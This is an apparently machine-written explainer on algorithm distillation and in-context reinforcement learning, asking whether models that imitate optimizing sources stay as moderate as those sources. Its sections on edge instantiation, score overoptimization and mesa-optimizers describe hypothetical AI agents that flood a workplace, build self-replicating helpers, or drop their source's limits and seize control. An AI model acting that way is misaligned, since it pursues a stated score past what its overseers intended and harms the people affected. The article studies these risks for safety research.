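# Imitating optimizing processes: algorithm distillation, in-context reinforcement learning and the moderation of imitation

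## Distribution matching, reward maximization and the source of the data

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a model learns to act from a record of how someone or something else acted, such as a driver's steering, a chess program's moves or the text people have put on the internet. The model learns to predict each action from what came before it. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a score for the results, and adjusts itself to get higher scores. Several researchers think imitation is safer. Byrnes (2026) gives the usual reason in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*: reinforcement learning and search find whatever actions maximize an objective, however unpleasant, whereas a model that imitates people picks up their ordinary lack of ruthlessness.

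That reason depends on what the record contains. Engineers also train models on the learning histories of reinforcement-learning programs, from their first poor attempts to their last good ones, on moves that a search program picked out of thousands, and on the work of fully trained experts. These models get no reward for scoring well, but some of them score higher as they act, with no change to their weights (the internal numbers that training sets). Moeini, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, call this behavior in-context reinforcement learning. The model solves a new task by reading its own record of actions and observations.

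### What log-loss measures

A policy is a rule that gives a probability to every available action in every situation. A reward is a number that the task attaches to an action in a situation, such as 1 for a winning chess move and 0 for any other. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) write J for a policy's expected reward, the total it collects on average over one run of the task.

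The situation can include the past. *Scalable In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Recurrent Algorithm Distillation* (Ma, Zheng and Xiao, 2026) defines the context as the full sequence of observations, actions and rewards up to and including the current observation. In practice a model reads only the recent part of this history. A learning program also chooses its next action based on a history, since that action depends on its earlier actions and their rewards. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (Laskin, Wang and colleagues, 2022) accordingly uses the word "algorithm" for any policy whose input is a history long enough to span several rounds of learning.

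The source is the process that produced the record, and the imitator is the model that learns to predict the source. Before each recorded action, the imitator assigns a probability to every action the source might take. Its penalty, the log-loss, is minus the logarithm of the probability it assigned to the action the source took. With natural logarithms, the penalty is 0 for a probability of 1, 0.69 for one half and 4.6 for one hundredth. Laskin and colleagues include the rewards in the imitator's context, while Foster and colleagues study imitators that are given no information about rewards. In both settings, the penalty does not depend on how much reward an action earned.

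What kind of behavior makes this penalty smallest? Fix one context, and let p(a) be the probability that the source takes action a and q(a) the probability that the imitator gives to it. Summing over actions, the expected log-loss is

L(q) = −Σ p(a) log q(a).

Subtracting and adding Σ p(a) log p(a) splits it in two:

L(q) = −Σ p(a) log p(a) + Σ p(a) log [p(a)/q(a)] = H(p) + KL(p‖q).

H(p) is the entropy of the source, a measure of how unpredictable its actions are. It does not depend on q, so training cannot change it. The other term, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the imitator from the source, is never negative. Since log z is at most z − 1 for any positive z, −KL = Σ p(a) log [q(a)/p(a)] is at most Σ [q(a) − p(a)], which is at most zero, and equality holds only if q and p agree on every action. The lowest possible loss is therefore H(p), and only an exact copy of the source attains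 it. This split is standard, and *A Brief Introduction to Machine Learning for Engineers* (2017) uses it to explain why minimizing log-loss is equivalent to minimizing the divergence.

Training with this optimum is called distribution matching. Reward maximization has a different optimum. If action a scores r(a), the expected score is the weighted average Σ q(a) r(a), which is largest when all the weight is on the highest score.

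The exact match has two important weaknesses. Ma and colleagues state the equality between imitator and source for histories that the source can produce. The loss does not constrain the imitator on any other history, and an imitator that acts for itself may well reach one. Murphy's overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that, in imitation generally, a policy with a small error on the expert's situations can have a large error on the situations its own actions lead to. The divergence also penalizes errors unevenly, so it does little to discourage small probabilities on strange actions. An imitator that gives probability zero to something the source does incurs an infinite loss, but giving 1% to something the source never does adds only 0.01 to the loss.

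### Ten plans

Suppose a task allows ten plans. One is extreme and scores 10, while the other nine score 5 on average. A reward maximizer takes the extreme plan every time.

Suppose a cautious source chooses the extreme plan 1% of the time and spreads its other choices evenly over the remaining nine plans. A perfect imitator does the same, so its mean score is 0.01 × 10 + 0.99 × 5 = 5.05. If a heavily optimized source chooses the extreme plan 95% of the time, a perfect imitator trained by the same method averages 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 5 = 9.75.

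| How often the model takes the extreme plan | Mean score | Log-loss on the cautious source's record | Log-loss on the optimized source's record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.05 | 2.23 | 4.49 |
| 95% | 9.75 | 5.14 | 0.31 |
| Always | 10 | infinite | infinite |

On the cautious record, the model that scores 9.75 has more than twice the loss of the cautious model, which scores 5.05, so training makes it more cautious. The cautious model has the higher loss on the optimized record, and training there removes its caution. The pure maximizer has the highest loss on both records, because both sources sometimes choose a plan to which it gives no probability.

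Some researchers consider it a defect that distribution matching takes no account of the score. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (2025) treats distribution matching as harder than giving good answers, which is what matters for a question-answering system, and cites work by Kalai and Vempala according to which the two aims may conflict. A faithful copy of everybody's answers is of little use to someone who wants the best answer, but it may be what someone worried about the tenth plan wants.

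Reinforcement learning on real language models tends to behave as the example suggests. *MaD-RL* (2026), from Meta Superintelligence Labs, reports that the dominant recipes reduce the variety of a model's outputs by concentrating probability on a single mode, and *GFlowRL* (2026) describes the same tendency toward the answer with the highest reward. But the two kinds of training overlap. Engineers often add a penalty for moving far from the starting model, and *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) shows that one such penalized objective has its own target distribution, which is the starting distribution with each answer's probability multiplied by a factor that depends only on its reward. In the ten-plan example, if the cautious source is the starting point and every ordinary plan scores exactly 5, a weak penalty (a weight of 1) raises the extreme plan's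 probability from 1% to about 80%, while a penalty ten times as strong raises it only to about 2%.

A model that matches a distribution perfectly can also be almost a maximizer, if the distribution is close to a maximizer's. *GFlowRL* trains a model to match a target distribution in which an answer's probability grows exponentially with its reward. If each plan's probability is proportional to e raised to its score, the extreme plan gets 94% of the probability.

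### Extreme solutions and moderation

The reason to fear the extreme plan comes from an older idea in AI safety. *Edge Instantiation*, an entry on the AI safety research website Alignment Forum, proposes that for most goals people might write down, the highest-scoring solution lies at a "weird extreme" of what is possible. In its stock example, the sorcerer's apprentice, someone tells an artificial agent to fill a cauldron, with four buckets of water in mind, and the agent floods the workplace because its goal counted more water as better. The entry credits the computer scientist Stuart Russell with the general observation that maximizing some features of a solution tends to drive the unconstrained features to extreme values.

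An extreme solution scores very high on the stated goal by going far outside what the people who set the goal had in mind. In the ten-plan example, the tenth plan is the flood. The formula gives it a score of 10, but that score doesn't measure how the owner of the workplace would rate it. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) works out a small case in which a flawed score and the true value diverge. A program draws some number of outputs from a list of five kinds and keeps the one that the flawed score ranks highest. The true value of the kept output starts at 0.31, rises to about 0.68 as the program draws more outputs, and then falls toward 0.10 as the program settles on the one output that the flawed score overrates.

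A moderate policy gives little probability to extreme solutions and does not push the score ever higher. It can still be skilled, just as a carpenter can be excellent at carrying out ordinary plans. It can also be harmful in other ways. A model that imitates a spiteful but unambitious person, for example, would be moderate but still spiteful. Even if a model has only a 1% chance of taking the extreme plan at each choice, it has a 95% chance of taking it at least once in 300 independent choices.

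Moderation in this sense is hard to get by instruction. *Edge Instantiation* considers an agent whose goal is worth 1 if the cauldron holds at least four buckets and 0 otherwise, so extra water adds no value. The agent can still raise its chance of success from 99.9% to 99.99% by building helpers that repeatedly refill the cauldron. An agent that accepts any plan above some threshold does no better, because a plan that floods the room also passes the threshold. Imitation offers another route, because a cautious source seldom floods the room and log-loss penalizes an imitator that floods it often.

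### Sources that optimize

A source can optimize in three ways, and each leaves a different record.

A learner's actions go from poor to good over the course of the record, and what it does next depends on which earlier actions brought reward. To predict the learner well across the whole history, an imitator has to anticipate this improvement. Even a simple rule that tries each slot machine in a row and then returns to the one that paid best produces such a history, without deep learning.

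A planner searches before each act by comparing the expected results of many options, then carries out one. The record usually contains only the option it chose. Suppose a planner draws 300 candidates from the cautious source's habits and keeps the one with the highest score. There is a 95% chance that the extreme plan is among the 300, so this planner is the heavily optimized source of the example, even though all its candidates come from the cautious source's habits. An imitator that copies its choices perfectly will produce the extreme plan at the same rate in a single prediction, whether or not the imitator searches.

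A finished expert is one whose optimization ended before its behavior was recorded. Foster and colleagues used such experts in their experiments. Reinforcement learning had already trained them to walk in a simulator or play an Atari game, and the imitator learned only from the resulting behavior. The theory does not require this training, since its expert is an arbitrary policy that is "not assumed to be optimal".

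People combine all three, since they learn, plan ahead and carry the results of earlier training. This makes human text hard to classify. Byrnes suspects that language models copy what a person knows before and after a month of study much better than they copy the learning in between. If he is right, training a model to imitate data that includes learners need not produce a model that learns. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026), a survey, calls the distribution of histories the critical design variable for models trained on learning records.

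### Is imitation moderate only when its source is?

The decomposition implies that a perfect imitator is exactly as moderate as its source in contexts the source can produce. Real imitators have limited data and short contexts, and they act in situations the source never encountered. Experiments can test how moderate they are if we divide the question into smaller ones.

Foster and colleagues measure how far an imitator's expected score falls short of its source's as J(source) − J(imitator). They prove that log-loss training shrinks this gap as the number of recorded runs grows, provided the policy class can represent the source. This matters because an optimized source would be a minor concern if its imitators always stayed far behind it. An imitator that consistently scores higher than its source must differ from it somewhere, since an exact copy would have the same expected score, and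 it is then important to know in which direction it differs.

A score cannot show whether the imitator keeps the source's limits. A source may stop early, stay within a budget, look only a few steps ahead or refuse some actions, and an imitator might match its score while dropping any of these habits. Researchers have paid less attention to this; *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) observes that earlier work on in-context learning mainly studied reward maximization. Moderation also depends on how long the imitator keeps improving. An imitator that improves and then levels off where its source did is still a copy, but one that goes on improving with more experience, past anything in its training record, would fail the second half of the definition of moderation even if it did no damage.

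Laskin and colleagues hold that log-loss training on learning histories (algorithm distillation) produces a model that itself learns by trial and error. But in *Caution when interpreting DeepMind's in-context RL paper*, Marks (2022) suspects that their models learned a simple shortcut of returning to wherever the last reward came from. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue that a good imitator of humans keeps human restraint, because seizing control of the world would be a very bad imitation of anyone. In *Imitation learning considered unsafe*, by contrast, Krueger (2019) fears that a model that imitates a planner may become a planner itself, a so-called mesa-optimizer, and lose the original's limits on how far ahead to look or how much a higher score is worth.

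## The case that imitating a learner produces a learner

The claim that imitating a learner produces a learner rests mainly on work by Laskin and colleagues at DeepMind, who introduced algorithm distillation in October 2022. Other researchers had already built models that improved on new tasks while their weights stayed fixed, but had trained them using reward.

### Learning to learn from reward

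Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, trained a recurrent network, which carries an internal state forward from one step to the next. For each randomly drawn task, the network played several episodes, each a single attempt from start to finish. At each step it received its latest observation, its last action, the reward for that action and a signal if the episode had ended. They reset the internal state only when the task changed, so it carried over from one episode to the next.

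An ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm then adjusted the weights to raise the total reward over all the episodes of a task. This objective encourages exploration, because the network can increase the total by giving up some reward in the first episode to learn something that helps in later ones. After training, the weights were fixed, so the network held whatever it learned about a new task in its internal state. The name RL² refers to this nesting of a fast learning procedure inside a slow one.

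The simplest test was the multi-armed bandit, a row of slot machines ("arms") with unknown chances of paying out. A player has to divide a limited number of pulls between trying arms and returning to the one that seems best. With 10 arms and 100 pulls, the network of Duan and colleagues averaged 83.5 payouts, compared with 49.9 for random play and 82.8 for the Gittins index, a rule mathematicians designed for this kind of problem. The network also learned to find targets in small mazes. Its successful routes took 52 steps in the first episode and 39 in the second, though it sometimes searched again for a target it had already found.

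*Learning to reinforcement learn* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2016) developed the same idea in parallel. It stressed that the procedure inside the network can be very different from the algorithm that trained it, including in how it explores.

One result in *RL²* anticipates algorithm distillation. In the hardest bandit setting, with 50 arms and 500 pulls, a network trained on reward collected 438.9 payouts, against 463.7 for the Gittins index. To find out whether the network or its training was at fault, Duan and colleagues trained the same kind of network to predict the Gittins index's choices. On new bandits, this imitator did as well as the Gittins index. Imitation had produced a network that explored and then settled on a good arm, and in this setting it worked better than training on reward.

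But the Gittins rule is a fixed formula. A reinforcement-learning agent based on a neural network changes its weights as it learns, often over thousands of episodes, and it was much less obvious that a model with frozen weights could imitate that.

### How algorithm distillation works

Before 2022, several groups had trained large sequence models on the records of game-playing agents. These models could play, but they did not get better at a new task by practicing it. Laskin and colleagues suspected that the training data was the reason. Some of the models had learned from finished experts, whose records show no improvement. Others had learned from agents that were still improving, but with contexts too short to show the improvement. One well-known model for Atari games read only 10 to 17 steps at a time, while a single game can last for hundreds or thousands.

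Algorithm distillation starts by collecting complete learning histories. The researchers sample a task, train a reinforcement-learning agent on it until the agent stops improving, and save every observation, action and reward in order. They repeat this for many tasks, training a new agent for each one.

Next they cut windows from random places in the histories. A window has to span more than one episode, so that it can contain a failure and what the agent did after it. It cannot span a whole history, because they used a transformer, a type of network whose computation grows with the square of the length of its input.

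The model then predicts each action in the window from what came before it, and training lowers the log-loss:

L(θ) = −Σₙ Σₜ log P_θ(aₜ | hₜ₋₁, oₜ).

Here n runs over the tasks and t over the steps, aₜ is the action the agent took, oₜ is what it observed just before, and hₜ₋₁ is the earlier history, including rewards. Training changes only the weights θ. Some earlier models also took a target score as an input, so a user could ask for good play by entering a high number. Laskin and colleagues left this input out.

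In the test, the model starts a new task with an empty context and frozen weights. It samples an action from its own predictions, the environment returns an observation and a reward, and both go into the context. When the context is full, the oldest steps drop out. If the score rises from one episode to the next, the context must be the cause, since nothing else in the model has changed.

The networks were small, with four layers. During training, the researchers hid about a third of the input at random, which kept the networks from memorizing the histories.

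### Why good prediction requires an improved policy

If a window ends just after the source has learned something, the source's next action comes from its new policy, but the actions in the window come mostly from the old one. A model that only continued the behavior in the window would always be slightly behind the source.

The decomposition of log-loss gives the price of being out of date, which is the divergence between the new policy and the old. Suppose there are two possible moves, and the source made the right one half the time during the window but makes it 60% of the time now. A model that still predicts 50% pays, on average,

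0.6 ln(0.6/0.5) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.5) ≈ 0.02

more per action than a model that predicts the new policy. This is a small penalty, and training might well fail to remove it. If the window covers enough learning for the rate to rise from 50% to 90%, the penalty for predicting 50% is 0.37, about eighteen times as large. The pressure to anticipate improvement therefore depends on how much improvement fits into the context.

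A model could predict well on the training tasks by memorizing what each agent eventually learned. Memorizing doesn't help on a new task, where the better policy depends on facts, such as the location of a goal, that appear only in the record of that task. A model that predicts well across many tasks needs a way to infer the better policy from the record. Laskin and colleagues call this a policy improvement operator.

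When the model chooses its own actions, it starts with a record of poor play and predicts what a learner would do next, which is to play slightly better. Those better actions enter the context, and the model's next prediction builds on them. The improvement should stop where the source learner's did, because the last part of each training history shows an agent that has finished learning and repeats the same behavior.

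### A worked example with two arms

The argument is easiest to check with a source whose rule fits on one line. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, analyzed such a rule for bandits whose payouts lie between 0 and 1. It belongs to a family known as upper confidence bound (UCB) rules. After t pulls in total, it gives each arm the score

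average payout so far + √(2 ln t / n),

where n is the number of times the player has pulled that arm, and it pulls the arm with the highest score. The square root is a bonus for uncertainty. It shrinks as an arm gets more pulls and grows slowly while the arm waits, so the rule never abandons an arm for good. Auer and colleagues proved that the expected loss from not always playing the best arm grows only with the logarithm of the number of pulls.

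Suppose the rule takes over from a careless player who has pulled arm A eight times, for an average of 0.6, and arm B twice, for an average of 0.4. (Left to itself, the rule would have returned to B sooner.) The scores are

A: 0.6 + √(2 ln 10 / 8) = 1.36

B: 0.4 + √(2 ln 10 / 2) = 1.92.

The rule pulls B, although B has paid less. If the averages stay as they are, it pulls B four times in a row before it goes back to A. By the hundredth pull, A has had 70 pulls and B has had 30, and the scores are

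A: 0.6 + √(2 ln 100 / 70) = 0.963

B: 0.4 + √(2 ln 100 / 30) = 0.954.

Now the rule pulls A.

An imitator has to get both of these predictions right. If it copies past frequencies, it gives B a probability of 20% after ten pulls, for a log-loss of 1.61, where a perfect prediction would have a log-loss of zero. If it assigns probability 1 to the arm with the higher average, its loss is infinite. If it always predicts the less familiar arm, it is right after ten pulls and wrong after a hundred. To predict well in general, the imitator has to weigh the averages against the counts much as the rule does. When it acts on those predictions, it explores B because the source would have done so.

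Experiments support this. Ma and colleagues trained transformers on UCB histories from 1,000 bandits and found that they performed about as well as UCB on 100 new ones. In *When Greedy Wins*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained language models of up to 7 billion parameters in a similar way. Over 300 pulls of new bandits, their larger imitator earned an average of 1.05 per pull and UCB earned 1.04. The imitator permanently abandoned the best arm within the first 50 pulls in four of 64 runs, and UCB did so in two. This study is weaker evidence that imitation can uncover a learning rule, because its training examples spelled out the UCB arithmetic for each choice, whereas the transformers of Ma and colleagues were given only the choices and rewards.

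### From odd arms to even arms

Laskin and colleagues also began with a bandit, which had ten arms and allowed 100 pulls. The rewards lay under odd-numbered arms 95% of the time in the training tasks and under even-numbered arms 95% of the time in the test.

One model imitated UCB histories, a second learned from reward by the RL² method, and a third imitated only experts. On bandits like those in training, the UCB imitator and the RL² model both learned reliably, while the expert imitator did only slightly better than chance. After the switch to even arms, only the UCB imitator still learned well, and it came close to UCB itself.

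This is probably because the UCB formula ignores an arm's number, so an exact copy of UCB would play just as well after the switch. Training on reward encourages a network to try odd arms first, since this gets more reward in 95% of the training tasks, but the habit hurts performance when the rewards move. In this case the imitator adapted better because it had copied a general rule, while the reward-trained network had fitted itself to its training tasks.

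### Dark rooms and a water maze

UCB is a formula, so the bandit experiment could not show whether a model can imitate an agent that learns by changing its weights. To test this, Laskin and colleagues used four environments in which the agent cannot see its goal and has to find it through rewards.

| Environment | What the agent has to find | Steps per episode | Possible tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
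| Dark Room | A goal square in a 9 × 9 room; every step on it pays 1 | 20 | 81 |
| Dark Room (Hard) | A goal square in a 17 × 17 room that pays only once | 20 | 289 |
| Dark Key-to-Door | An invisible key and then an invisible door in a 9 × 9 room; each pays 1 | 50 | 6,561 |
| Watermaze | A hidden platform in a 3D maze, seen as a camera image | 50 | Unlimited |

In the dark rooms, the agent observes only its own coordinates. The researchers collected 2,000 learning histories for this environment from A3C, a reinforcement-learning algorithm in which many copies of an agent play at once and pool what they learn. For Watermaze, they collected 4,000 histories from a version of DQN, which learns to estimate how much reward each action will eventually bring. They then gave each trained imitator up to 1,000 episodes on a new task in the dark rooms and 160 in the maze.

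The imitators improved with practice in all four environments. The researchers compared them with an RL² model trained on reward for a billion steps, which served as an approximate upper limit. The imitators matched its final score in the dark rooms and came within 13% of it in Watermaze. In Dark Key-to-Door, the histories covered fewer than 2,000 of the 6,561 combinations of key and door, yet the imitator reached near-optimal play on test tasks that were mostly new to it.

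Training in Dark Room (Hard) departed slightly from pure imitation because the researchers used label smoothing, which trains a model as if the source had sometimes acted at random. At the strength they chose, the ideal model would follow the source 80% of the time and pick an action at random otherwise. This improved in-context learning, so part of the model's exploration in that environment may come from the smoothing rather than the source.

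The imitators also needed fewer steps than their sources to perform well. Laskin and colleagues attribute this to pooled learning. Each copy of an A3C agent benefits from the discoveries of 99 others, so its record shows faster progress than its own experience could have produced, and the imitator learns to improve at that pace. Training on a thinned-out history of a single agent had a similar effect. The source's final score was slightly higher than the imitator's, but the source needed a separately trained network for each task, while the imitator used one network for all of them.

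Ma and colleagues later trained imitators on the histories of a different algorithm, PPO, in both 9 × 9 environments, and these imitators also improved on new tasks. In Dark Key-to-Door, PPO itself was far from optimal, which limited the imitators. Methods that used extra information, such as the optimal actions, scored higher.

### What the improvement depends on

If the models learn from their own record, they should stop learning when the record is too short. Laskin and colleagues varied the context length in one of the dark rooms and found the first signs of improvement at about one episode, when the context at the start of a new episode still contains most of the last one. Near-optimal learning required a context of two to four episodes.

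Ma and colleagues interrupted a bandit game after 50 pulls with a stretch of random actions that earned nothing, then resumed it. A model whose context was too short to include the pulls before the interruption had to explore the arms again, because its knowledge of them had been only in the context.

The number of training tasks also matters. In Dark Key-to-Door, models trained on 1, 9 or 18 tasks showed no in-context learning on new ones. Models trained on 37, 75 or 151 tasks improved somewhat over 300 episodes but still played badly, and those trained on 1,212 and 2,424 tasks did best. With few tasks, a model can probably predict its data by remembering where the goals are, which becomes less useful as the number of tasks grows. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* lists several later methods that reorder, filter or add noise to the training histories to make improvement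 easier to learn.

The most direct test of the improvement operator used partial demonstrations. Laskin and colleagues selected stretches of play, ranging from nearly random to nearly expert, from held-out Dark Room learning histories. They placed a stretch in the model's context and had the model continue from it. The model trained on learning histories improved on the demonstration until its play was close to optimal, and it got there sooner when the demonstration was better. A model trained on expert play improved slightly at first and then stayed at about the level of the demonstration.

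Both models had the same architecture, context length and loss, and here they received the same demonstrations. Because only one was trained on data that showed agents improving, it surpassed the demonstrations while the other continued them.

The imitators' weaknesses also suggest that they copy the learning process. *Distilling Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for In-Context Model-Based Planning* (2025) reports that such models inherit suboptimal behavior from their source algorithms, mainly because those algorithms update their policies gradually. A model that had only learned to recognize tasks should perform well as soon as it identified the task, whereas a copy of the learning process should improve gradually.

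### Why imitating experts failed

The most informative comparison in the study is with expert distillation, which applies the same training to the records of finished experts. In Dark Room, Dark Room (Hard) and Watermaze, the expert imitators' scores stayed flat or fell as they practiced, even though an expert's record contains the best actions available.

An expert policy in Dark Room already has the goal's location and goes straight there in every episode, so its records contain no searches or failed episodes. On a new task, a model trained to imitate the expert would have to search for the goal without any examples of how to search or respond to failure. Log-loss does not constrain the model's behavior after histories that the expert never produces.

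Marks gives a similar account in *Caution when interpreting DeepMind's in-context RL paper*. Every episode in the expert data ends in success, so the rewards carry almost no information and training doesn't teach the model to react to them. Marks guesses that the expert imitator picks some goal position from its training data and keeps walking to it, whether or not it gets a reward.

Expert imitators did improve a little in Dark Key-to-Door, but this exception supports the explanation. That environment moves the agent to a random square at the start of each episode, and Laskin and colleagues point out that this sometimes puts it next to the key. The imitator then finds the key without having to search, and its context begins to look like an expert's.

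The comparison suggests that a more heavily optimized source does not always produce a more capable imitator. The finished experts were the most optimized agents available, but their imitators had almost no ability to handle a new task. The clumsy early episodes made the learning histories valuable because they showed how an agent gets from ignorance to competence. An engineer who removes failures from a dataset to improve it may therefore also prevent the model from learning from its own failures.

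### Agents inside generative models

The result drew attention from people who study AI risk. Some researchers took algorithm distillation as further evidence that a generative model, which learns to produce data like its training data, can contain agents. This went against a common hope that such a model would remain a mere predictor. At least one reader called the result a proof of concept for a powerful mesa-optimizer, a model that itself optimizes. Marks recalls that many acquaintances reacted strongly, and that the paper at first looked like strong evidence of a mesa-optimizer that nobody had deliberately built.

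Others concluded only that a model can learn to act like an agent by imitating agents, since the training data consisted entirely of agents pursuing rewards. The experiments give no reason to expect an agent to appear in a model trained on other kinds of data. They also don't show a model giving up reward now to gain more in later episodes, which is the behavior that worries people most about mesa-optimizers. One commenter on Marks's post was not at all surprised, because generative models were already fairly good at simulating agents and a crude learning algorithm is one more thing to simulate.

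Anyone who holds this last view accepts much of what Laskin and colleagues claim. If a model simulates a learner well enough to find an invisible key and door it has never encountered, its score goes up whether we call that learning or simulating a learner. The disagreement that matters for moderation is about how much learning the model simulates. Byrnes (2026), in *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, doubts that frozen weights can reproduce what a real learner does over millions of updates. The shortcut that Marks suspects would involve very little learning.

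## The case that these models learn shortcuts and not learning algorithms

Marks and Byrnes both doubt that algorithm distillation produces a learner, but their main reasons differ. Marks, writing soon after the experiments came out in 2022, thinks the tasks were so easy that a model could do well on them with a simple trick. Byrnes, writing in March 2026, thinks that no transformer with frozen weights could copy a long course of learning, whatever the tasks. Harder tests could settle Marks's doubt but would not address much of Byrnes's argument.

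### Returning to the last reward

Each of the study's imitators was trained and tested within a single environment. In Dark Room, the 81 tasks differ only in which square of the room is the goal, and Marks considers them separate tasks only under a "pathologically narrow" notion of a task. According to Marks, many people who skimmed the study wrongly thought the model had trained on varied tasks, such as different Atari games, and had then learned a game that wasn't in its training data. Only a fairly general learning algorithm could explain such a result.

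Once the record contains an episode that ended at the goal, it also contains the solution. From then on a model needs only the following procedure:

1. Look in the context for an episode that ended with a reward of 1.
2. If there is one, walk to the square where the agent stood when that episode ended.
3. If there is none, move around more or less at random.

After the first success, no algorithm could do much better, because the farthest square is eight steps from the start, an episode lasts 20 steps, and the goal never moves. The score therefore rises from one episode to the next, as it would for a real learner, although the procedure has no general method for exploring or planning.

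Marks strongly suspects that the imitators learned something like this, with a few refinements. For example, they might play badly when the record looks like a beginner's, or try a different part of the room after a failed episode. Marks had not examined the models themselves, so this was a conjecture about what would be enough to produce the results. Marks also proposed a test of it. If a model trained on Dark Room could learn in context to collect keys and unlock boxes, Marks would take that as strong evidence of a mesa-optimizer with a reasonably general learning algorithm.

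### What the shortcut explains

The shortcut accounts well for the failure of expert distillation. An expert goes to the goal in every episode, so the rules "go where the last reward came from" and "go where the last episode went" predict the same moves, and log-loss on expert records cannot favor one over the other. A model that learns the second rule will keep walking to an empty square on a new task, much as Marks guesses the expert imitators did. Learning histories distinguish the two rules because they include early episodes that ended in the wrong place and that the source did not keep repeating. On this account, the early failures teach the model to base its moves on past rewards, but they don't teach it how to learn.

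The effect of context length also fits the shortcut explanation. Laskin and colleagues saw the first signs of improvement when the context held about one episode, and the shortcut needs room for one successful episode. They also found that the imitator improved faster when they started it with a better demonstration, which is more likely to include a visit to the goal and so show where the goal is.

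A model can solve any of the 6,561 possible tasks in Dark Key-to-Door by remembering two squares, the key's and the door's. A random sample of 1,212 tasks contains fewer than a fifth of the possible pairs, but the key and the door each appear on every one of the 81 squares about 15 times. A model trained on that sample has therefore had practice returning to every square. A sample of 18 tasks covers at most 18 key squares, and models trained on so few tasks showed no in-context learning on new ones.

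One commenter on Marks's post asked why the model, if it had learned to imitate a whole training run, was so bad at imitating the slow part. The commenter guessed that copying the last good episode is so easy that it skews the rest of the model's behavior. Laskin and colleagues attribute the difference in speed to each source agent drawing on the discoveries of many others. The two explanations could both be true.

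The strongest support for Marks came a year later. *Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning from Noise Distillation* (2023) used histories generated by a program that already knew where the goal was, with noise added to its moves so that the record looked like a learner's progress. Models trained on these histories still improved in context on unseen goals, in both Dark Room and Dark Key-to-Door. The paper also reports that the models could outperform the policies behind their data when those policies were suboptimal. Improvement in these environments is therefore poor evidence that a model has extracted a learning rule from its source, since this source had none. But that does not make the improvement harmless, because a model that outperforms the policies in its data is no longer just copying them.

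### Where the shortcut falls short

The bandit experiment is harder to explain this way. Laskin and colleagues moved most of the rewards from odd arms to even arms after training, and the imitator still did nearly as well as UCB, the rule it had copied. A model that could only recognize familiar tasks would have failed, because the good arms were now in unfamiliar places. Returning to the last reward would still work after the move, because that habit doesn't depend on which arm paid. But bandit arms typically pay by chance, so a player who always goes back to the arm that paid last never finds out whether another arm pays more often.

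It is easy to estimate what this costs. Suppose there are ten arms whose chances of paying are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A player tries arms at random until one pays. Better arms are more likely to be the first to pay, so the average chance of paying for the arm that does is

∫₀¹ p · 2p dp = 2/3.

The player then stays with that arm for good, because the last reward always came from it, and collects about 66 payouts in 100 pulls. In the similar bandit that Duan and colleagues used, random play collected 49.9 and the Gittins index collected 82.8. The shortcut would thus gain about half as much over random play as the Gittins index does.

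The rewards in the experiment by Laskin and colleagues were uneven, which changes these figures. If the good arms gave a reward almost every time, the shortcut would lose little reward. But Ma and colleagues also found that transformers trained on UCB histories matched UCB on new bandits. An imitator can probably learn a real rule for weighing evidence, at least when its source follows one as simple as UCB.

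Dark Room (Hard) gives some reason to doubt the third step of the procedure. If an agent picks at random among the five possible actions (four moves and standing still), its typical distance from the center after 20 steps is √(20 × 4/5) = 4 squares, so it would soon find most goals in the small room. In the 17 × 17 room, a corner is 16 steps away, and to reach it the agent must pick one of the two right directions at least 16 times out of 20. This happens less than once in 3,000 episodes, and the tests lasted only 1,000. An imitator that does well in this room probably searches in a more directed way, perhaps by trying a new region after each failure, as Marks allows.

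Another commenter pointed to Watermaze, where the model has to navigate using camera images. Marks replied with the same explanation, that after a successful episode the model goes back to where that episode ended. The model does need to recognize places from images, but it can acquire that skill during training and use it with frozen weights, so success in the maze does not show that the model learns by a general method.

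A more general reply was that the experiments are only a beginning, and that even if a shortcut explains these results, the important question is how well a transformer can learn in context after training on harder tasks. Marks answered that a model can learn only from the experience in its context. One successful episode is enough in a dark room, but in a large environment where the same action can have different results, old observations would drop out of the context before the model could estimate how the environment works. When asked about two years later whether larger context windows had changed this view, Marks still expected abilities from in-context reinforcement learning to be a "rounding error" next to those from training.

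### Looking inside the models

Scores alone may not show whether a model has learned a shortcut or a learning algorithm, because both can produce the same curve. In the project proposal *Algorithm Distillation Interpretability*, Levoso Fernández suggested reproducing the experiments and working out what the networks compute, which is feasible because they have only four layers. One aim was to find out whether Marks is right that a model without a clue just mimics an incompetent learner, and whether the answer depends on model size and the number of tasks.

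Laskin and colleagues had published some evidence of this kind. They mapped which parts of the context the Dark Key-to-Door imitators used to choose an action, and found that the imitators used steps from several past episodes. The shortcut needs only the latest success, so this hints that the imitators were doing more than the shortcut. But a model that looks up the goal in several successful episodes at once would produce a similar map.

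*From Memories to Maps* (2025) studied a related model, a transformer trained to do in-context reinforcement learning on planning tasks inspired by rodent behavior. As the network read its record, it stored intermediate results alongside its memories of particular steps, then retrieved them when it had to choose an action. This strategy matched neither of the two standard kinds of reinforcement learning, which are to learn the value of actions directly and to plan with a model of the environment. The finding covers only one network and one family of tasks, but it shows that a model can learn something other than a shortcut or a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm.

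### Frozen weights and a million updates

Byrnes starts from what he calls "real" continual learning. His examples include AlphaZero, a program that mastered board games by playing against itself, and a human brain over a career. In such systems, one procedure chooses the next action while another permanently changes the weights to improve future actions. They can begin with no skill, build new knowledge on what they have just learned, and discover strategies that nobody has shown them. Byrnes argues that more memory cannot replace this process, and that no system of notes could substitute for the 20 years in which a 15-year-old grows into a leading expert.

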